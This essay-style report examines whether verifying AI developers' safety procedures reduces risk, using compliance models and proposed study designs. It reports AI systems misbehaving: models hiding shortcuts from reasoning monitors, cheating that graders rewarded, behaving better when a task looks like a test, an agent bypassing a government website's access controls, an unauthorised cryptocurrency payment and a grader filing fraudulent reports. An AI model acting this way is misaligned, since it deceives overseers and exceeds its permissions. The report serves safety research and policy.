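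Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), states that terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run. Yet signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

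If those signs are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number undisclosed rose from about 11 to 46. A regulator who counted only open mentions would still have seen a great success.

In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty suppressed the mentions. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, which might have come from the rest of the training. The run was also small, and Google did not use it for any product.

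Standard safety tests can miss problems too. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave much more widely. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three proposed remedies: mixing in good examples, training on good examples afterwards, and telling the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in that setting. All three greatly reduced or eliminated misbehaviour on standard questions, but it returned when a question resembled the bad training examples.

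In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, such as one from a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The set-up is artificial, and the remedies reduced misbehaviour even when cues like fishing were present. They could still help a developer who knew to look for such cues, but could be dangerous if the developer took a clean test as proof of safety.

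Automated graders, which score a model's work during training, can also reinforce the behaviour they should catch. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), points out that a grader that misses a cheat rewards it, which makes the model more likely to repeat it. In one case, an OpenAI model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds, and the grader marked some of the resulting answers correct.

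### Why test scores and incident counts mislead

Better test scores may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise tests. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives a reason for caution. Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of attempts at one task, but in only 7 percent after peralice added a sentence explaining that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 percent.

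The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. If they hold more generally, a score from an obvious test will overstate how well a model behaves in ordinary use. Chicken plants may have taken extra care while inspectors were sampling, but the carcasses could not respond to the test as a model might.

Counting incidents in real use avoids that problem but creates others. For example, the count can rise even when models have not become more dangerous. OpenAI released six reports on 16 September 2026 with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme. By 16 October its disclosure page listed 19 cases, Forlini reports. Most of the incidents had happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later.

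The 19 cases are concentrated in early summer, with fewer after that. Misbehaviour may have fallen because OpenAI has blocked its models from using the live internet during training and evaluation. But OpenAI may also not have found or published the later cases yet. The four cases it added that week all dated from June, and it had not known about three of them until August or September.

Better monitoring makes the figures even harder to interpret. When a developer monitors more of its agents' work, reported incidents can rise even as the true number falls, as can happen with injuries when a factory starts to record them more fully. After the incidents, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluation.

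An incident count is also hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks the agents performed. Nineteen cases in a million tasks would mean something different from 19 in a thousand, and a company that doubles its use of agents should expect more incidents even if each agent is as safe as before. Counts are also hard to compare between companies. *Alignment*, the web page of Anthropic's research team, describes an October 2026 report as giving examples of unintended actions by Claude, so we can't take a total from it to compare with OpenAI's 19.

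Finally, the cases vary too much in seriousness for the total to be very informative. One involved an unauthorised cryptocurrency payment, and in another an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. Nobody knows how much we can learn from either kind of event about the chance of a catastrophe.

### What verifying compliance is worth

Many proposals for AI regulation concentrate on verifying that developers follow their procedures. The value of doing so depends on how well the procedures work. If B is the risk without a procedure, c is the share of that risk at developers who follow the procedure, and e is the proportion by which it cuts their risk, then

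remaining risk = B × (1 − c × e)

The table shows how risk would change if outside checks raised compliance from 60 to 90 percent, for an effective procedure, a weak one and one that hides warning signs. Risk without the procedure is set at 100, and all the figures are illustrative.

| What the procedure does to a compliant developer's risk | Risk at 60% compliance | Risk at 90% compliance | Effect of the checks |
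|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts it by 20% | 88 | 82 | −6 |
| Cuts it by 2% | 98.8 | 98.2 | −0.6 |
| Raises it by 5% | 103 | 104.5 | +1.5 |

The checks and the rise in compliance are the same in every row. With the effective procedure, they remove 6 of every 100 points of risk. With the weak one they remove 0.6, and with the harmful one they add 1.5. A procedure could raise risk if it trained away the visible signs of a problem, leading the developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

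Experience in earlier industries suggests that a 20 percent improvement would be a good result. Injury rates fell by about that much after Californian employers had to fix specific failures in their safety programmes, though the estimate may be partly due to chance. Randomly assigned inspections by California's safety agency cut injuries by about 9 percent.

Replacing a weak procedure can reduce risk far more than enforcing it more strictly. If compliance stays at 60 percent but developers switch from a procedure that cuts risk by 2 percent to one that cuts it by 20 percent, risk falls from 98.8 to 88 percent of its level without any procedure. That drop of 10.8 points is 18 times the drop from stricter enforcement of the weak procedure.

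The formula omits the possibility that the developers who still evade the rule are also the most reckless. Those developers would then account for more than their share of the risk, and raising the number who comply would reduce risk less than it appears to.

An outside reviewer can judge whether a company's safety tests are good enough, as well as whether the company carried them out. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have recommended more night-time testing.

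### Verification between countries

The same reasoning applies to an agreement between countries. Suppose two governments agree that their developers will run safety tests before training a more powerful model. If the tests rarely find anything important, proof that both sides ran them gives little direct protection.

Verification might still help by building trust. A government that suspects its rival of skipping the tests has a reason to let its own developers skip them too, and reliable checks weaken that reason. Verification could also make a later agreement on better procedures easier to reach, because the inspectors and channels would already exist. An agreement that slows both countries equally may also give safety researchers more time, even when the tests catch nothing.

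But trusting a weak procedure can increase risk. If the tests cut risk by 2 percent, but both governments approve models 5 percent riskier than they would otherwise have accepted because they trust the tests, risk ends up about 3 percent higher than with no agreement (0.98 × 1.05 = 1.029).

Countries may also find it easiest to verify the least informative things. An inspector can check from logs that a developer ran a test, but would probably need to experiment on the model to find out whether the test detects dangerous behaviour. Governments would be most reluctant to give a rival that kind of access. Countries could therefore settle on checking documents and logs for diplomatic reasons, much as workplace inspectors settled on checking the written programme because it was quick.

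### Records as evidence about procedures

A better argument for verifying procedures that nobody has shown to work is that reliable records help people find out which ones do. OpenAI's report on the hospital data is useful in this way, even though the number 19 is not. The report identified a fault in a particular grader, and OpenAI says it has since improved its grading.

False records slow this learning. Suppose a procedure cuts misbehaviour by 20 percent, and researchers compare models recorded as having received it with models that did not. The measured reduction will be about 12 percent if only 60 percent of those records are true, and about 18 percent if checks raise that share to 90 percent. Detecting the 12 percent reduction takes roughly 2.25 times as much data as detecting the 18 percent one, because the amount needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

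For this purpose, a record has to show exactly what the developer did, which version of the model it did this to, what it expected to happen, and what happened on tests the model had not been trained for. A statement that the developer complied is not enough. The record also has to include failures. Kutasov and colleagues reported that their first attempt lowered misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent, which may save other companies from repeating it. A law that punished disappointing results would discourage such reports.

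However, if every developer applies the same procedure to every model, even perfect logs won't show what would have happened without it.

### Why the state laws won't settle the question

Unlike the state pollution laws, the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois don't let researchers compare regulated firms with unregulated ones. All three laws cover the same few developers, and each developer generally sells the same model across the country. A safeguard that a developer adds because of California's law also protects users in Texas, so Texas can't serve as the unregulated group.

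The laws' staggered dates don't help much in measuring their effects. California's law took effect a year before New York's, but the developers that New York will regulate were already following California's. Illinois will require audits of large developers from 2028, but any resulting improvement in their models will reach every state, so other states can't serve as a comparison. Some developers had also published safety frameworks before any law required them, so the period before the laws is not a clean baseline.

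Comparing large developers with those below the $500 million revenue threshold would not be much better, because smaller companies usually have less computing power and fewer safety staff, and their models may pose different risks.

Even an ideal experiment on whole companies would give weak evidence because there are so few of them. Suppose there were six large developers and a government randomly chose three for audits. If we ranked the companies by their safety records, the strongest possible result would be that all three audited companies ranked above the other three. Even if the audits had no effect, that would happen by chance one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three companies from six.

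### Studies that could replace the comparison

Researchers can make up for the small number of companies by studying training runs, agents or individual safety commitments instead. A developer could train 20 copies of a small model and apply a safety procedure to ten of them at random. Outsiders who didn't know which ten had received it would then test all 20. The tests should include situations far from the training examples, questions with and without the cues that Dubiński and colleagues found to matter, and tasks that don't look like tests. This would be too expensive for the largest models, and Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence that results from smaller models carry over to larger ones.

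They call for other laboratories to repeat their work, which would show whether a procedure depends on one company's methods. Some of the necessary cooperation exists. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. A shared measure like this could let companies compare a safeguard's effect on deception, for example, even if their models and training differ.

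An outside group could test whether a developer's process finds problems by planting faults. It could give the safety team 20 models, each secretly trained to misbehave in some situation, along with some clean ones. If the team found 14 of the 20 faults, its estimated detection rate would be 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 46 to 88 percent. Counting how often the team wrongly flagged clean models would show whether it was simply flagging almost everything. Planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones, so a good score would be less informative than a bad one.

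A developer could test safeguards in everyday use by randomly assigning agent tasks to the old or new safeguards. Suppose agents take an unauthorised action in 1 of every 1,000 tasks and a new safeguard halves the rate. A trial would need about 47,000 tasks in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A large developer might run that many quickly, whereas detecting a similar effect on chemical disasters would take decades. Independent reviewers would have to examine both groups in the same way, including tasks that the monitors had not flagged, or the trial would have the same problem as incident counts.

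None of these studies would show whether a law makes a reluctant company safer. To find out, regulators could have auditors choose at random which commitments in each framework to examine in depth each year, starting when the Illinois audits begin. Six developers with 30 commitments each would give researchers 180 commitments to compare instead of six companies. Researchers could then see whether the chosen commitments were better implemented than the rest a year later, and whether developers had strengthened them or rewritten them to promise less. But a company might improve the chosen commitments by taking staff away from the others, which would make the audits look more effective than they were.
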